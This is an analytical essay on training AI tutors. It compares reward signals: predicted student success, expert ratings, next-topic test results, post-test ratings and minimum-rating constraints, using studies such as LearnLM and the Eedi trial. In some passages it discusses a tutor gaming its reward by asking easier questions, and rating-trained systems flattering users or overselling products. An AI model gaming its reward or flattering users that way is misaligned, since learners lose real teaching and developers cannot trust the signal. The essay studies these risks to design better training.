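In one dialogue about a problem where Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, the student forgets to subtract her costs. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. LLMKT predicted a 59% chance that the student would answer correctly. The trained tutor asks only for 50 divided by 2, for which LLMKT predicted 84%. Both replies got 10 on the rubric, so their combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92.

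The trained tutor, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, averaged a predicted success of 0.65 on test dialogues, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. It scored 9.37 on the rubric, almost matching GPT-4o's 9.40.

Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether real students would learn more from the trained tutor. In the dialogues, people played the tutors and another language model played the students. Two volunteers ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. They put the trained tutor first more often, but they hardly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.06).

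The strawberry example also shows how a tutor could exploit the signal. Dividing 50 by 2 is a sensible small step for a confused student, but a tutor that chooses its own questions can raise predicted success by choosing easier ones. Faced with the pupil's equation 20 − 4(x − 3) = 8, it might ask for 4 times 3 and never ask about the minus sign. The rubric discourages this but doesn't measure it. The student also answers with the tutor's help, so the signal predicts assisted performance. Scarlatos and colleagues list testing students after the dialogue as a goal for future work. They would also like to add students' feelings and engagement to the reward, which could bring back the problems of ratings.

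In later research, *StudentSim* (2026) built its simulated student from the behaviour of real learners. Expert raters judged the resulting tutor more accurate and better at guiding students than one trained with a language model that was only instructed to act like a student. The paper also describes a 2025 method that rewards a tutor if the simulated student can solve the problem after the conversation ends, which removes the incentive to ask easy questions. If the simulated student learns from poor explanations, though, this method would still reward them.

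### Asking experts instead of learners

Google's LearnLM team trained its AI tutor on raters' labels instead of learners' opinions, and had experienced tutors evaluate it. In *LearnLM*, the tutors who played learners produced 2,360 conversations in 49 kinds of situation, and those who read the transcripts made 10,192 assessments, usually three for each pair of conversations.

The readers preferred LearnLM to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM was built from. The experts who had played the learners showed no substantial preference in either comparison. Both groups knew a lot about teaching, so the difference may come from the experience of being tutored. When those who had played learners preferred LearnLM, they more often mentioned that it challenged them or didn't simply give answers away. When they preferred another model, they were somewhat more likely to mention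 clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. One found LearnLM "a bit patronizing". These themes come from a sample of comments, and the differences in clarity and style are small, so they only hint at what real learners might say.

Expert judges would probably not reward a tutor for accepting −12 as the answer to −4 times −3, which makes their ratings safer than a pupil's thumbs-up. But experts can also misjudge teaching, and the LearnLM team says it is unclear how well high marks on its rubric translate into learning.

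### The first question of the next topic

The LearnLM team later ran a trial in which pupils had to answer questions without the tutor. It reports the results with Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British secondary schools use, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools over seven weeks. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor could edit or replace before the pupil saw them.

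The researchers then looked at three results. The first two columns of the table come from the same topic as the mistake, and the last column comes from the first question of the next topic, which builds on the earlier one.

| Help after the mistake | Same question, second attempt | Any later question on the topic | First question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
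| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Almost every pupil who had a tutor corrected the original mistake, which left little room for a difference between the two kinds of tutoring on the second attempt. The gap was larger on the next topic, at 5.5 percentage points in favour of supervised LearnLM. Under the researchers' model, there is a 95% probability that the true gap lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

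Tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised AI tutor beats a human one. It also covers only pupils who started the next topic on the same day, which left 328 cases with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors. Narrowing the interval to about 2 points either way would take roughly 12 times as many cases.

A pupil's answer to the first question of the next topic has an advantage over predicted success as a training signal, because the platform chooses the question and the tutor can't make it easier. Pupils answer it during ordinary lessons, so collecting it takes little extra work once the platform exists. But the answer doesn't show which of the tutor's ten messages helped, and a pupil can guess correctly a quarter of the time on a question with four options, so training on it would need far more conversations than training on ratings.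 It also measures learning within hours, so a tutor could do well on it even if pupils remember little a month later. The LearnLM team used it to evaluate a tutor but did not train on it.

Ratings would have been of little use for comparing the tutors in this trial. Only 27 pupils answered the survey, and they rated the two kinds of tutoring 3.9 out of 5 combined and hints 3.6. The lower rating for hints agrees with the test results, but the researchers report no separate rating for LearnLM.

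### Ratings after an unaided test

Developers could keep asking learners for ratings but ask later. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. Ratings given right after a conversation can reward a chatbot for making a product sound better than it is. The researchers therefore simulated the outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's needs, and collected feedback only after the simulated shopper had seen it.

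For a tutor, the equivalent would be to give the pupil a new equation to solve without help, show her whether she got it right, and then ask how useful the tutor was. A pupil who had copied the answer and then failed might give the tutor a lower rating. This should catch some cases in which a tutor confirms a wrong step, since the test would reveal the mistake.

Evidence from human learners suggests that a test alone won't correct ratings. The Turkish students didn't notice the harm done by the answer-giving tutor even after an unaided exam, though they didn't yet know their marks. Even after a test, Kornell and Bjork's participants still preferred the less effective way of studying. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 can't see that she would have scored 8 if the tutor had given her a hint instead of the answer. The students at Middlebury judged the effect of AI fairly well when asked about it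 directly, so asking a pupil how much the tutor changed her score may work better than asking whether it was helpful.

If the developer already has the pupil's test score, a rating given after the test adds little information about learning. It may still show whether the pupil is willing to use the tutor again.

### Ratings as a minimum

The low use of Khanmigo gives developers a reason to keep ratings from falling too far, but not to maximise them. They could train the tutor to maximise a measure of learning while keeping its average rating above a fixed level. The invented figures below compare three tutors by how often pupils consult them after a mistake and how much each consultation raises a pupil's chance of solving the next problem alone.

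| Tutor | Average rating | Consulted after | Gain per consultation | Gain per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 4.6 | 60% of mistakes | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Asks up to three questions, then explains | 4.0 | 40% of mistakes | 8 points | 3.2 points |
| Only asks questions | 3.1 | 15% of mistakes | 10 points | 1.5 points |

A developer who maximises ratings would choose the tutor that gives answers, and one who maximises the gain per consultation would choose the tutor that only asks questions. If the second developer also required a rating of at least 3.8, they would choose the middle tutor, which teaches the most overall.

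Setting a minimum rating differs from adding ratings to the reward with a fixed weight, as OpenAI did with thumbs data before the GPT-4o update. With a fixed weight, a large enough rise in ratings can always make up for a loss in learning, whereas ratings above a minimum add no reward. The developer can enforce the minimum by giving ratings some weight while the tutor is below it, then reducing that weight to zero once the tutor no longer needs it to stay above the minimum.

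The supervising tutors in the UK trial did something similar by hand. Of their changes to LearnLM's messages, 44.3% eased the pace, usually so that a pupil who had found the answer could move on. These changes affected about 11% of all the messages it drafted. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer, were asked another question about why it was right, and replied, "Can I go now?" A developer would have learned from those pupils' ratings that the questions had gone on too long. Every LearnLM session had a supervisor, so the trial can't show how much the edits contributed to the good results.

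Developers would have to find the right minimum rating by experiment, since these studies don't show at what rating pupils stop using a tutor. If the minimum is too high, it has the same effect as maximising ratings. If learning and liking conflict, training will tend to push the rating down to the minimum.

A developer who can test everyone offered the tutor, including those who never open it, doesn't need to set a minimum average rating. Pupils who avoid an unpleasant tutor would lower the average test score, so the measure of learning would already reflect low use. A minimum is useful because most training data come only from conversations that took place. But a tutor can meet the minimum even if a small group of beginners find every question bewildering, as long as everyone else is content. The developer could set a separate minimum for beginners if enough of them leave a rating.
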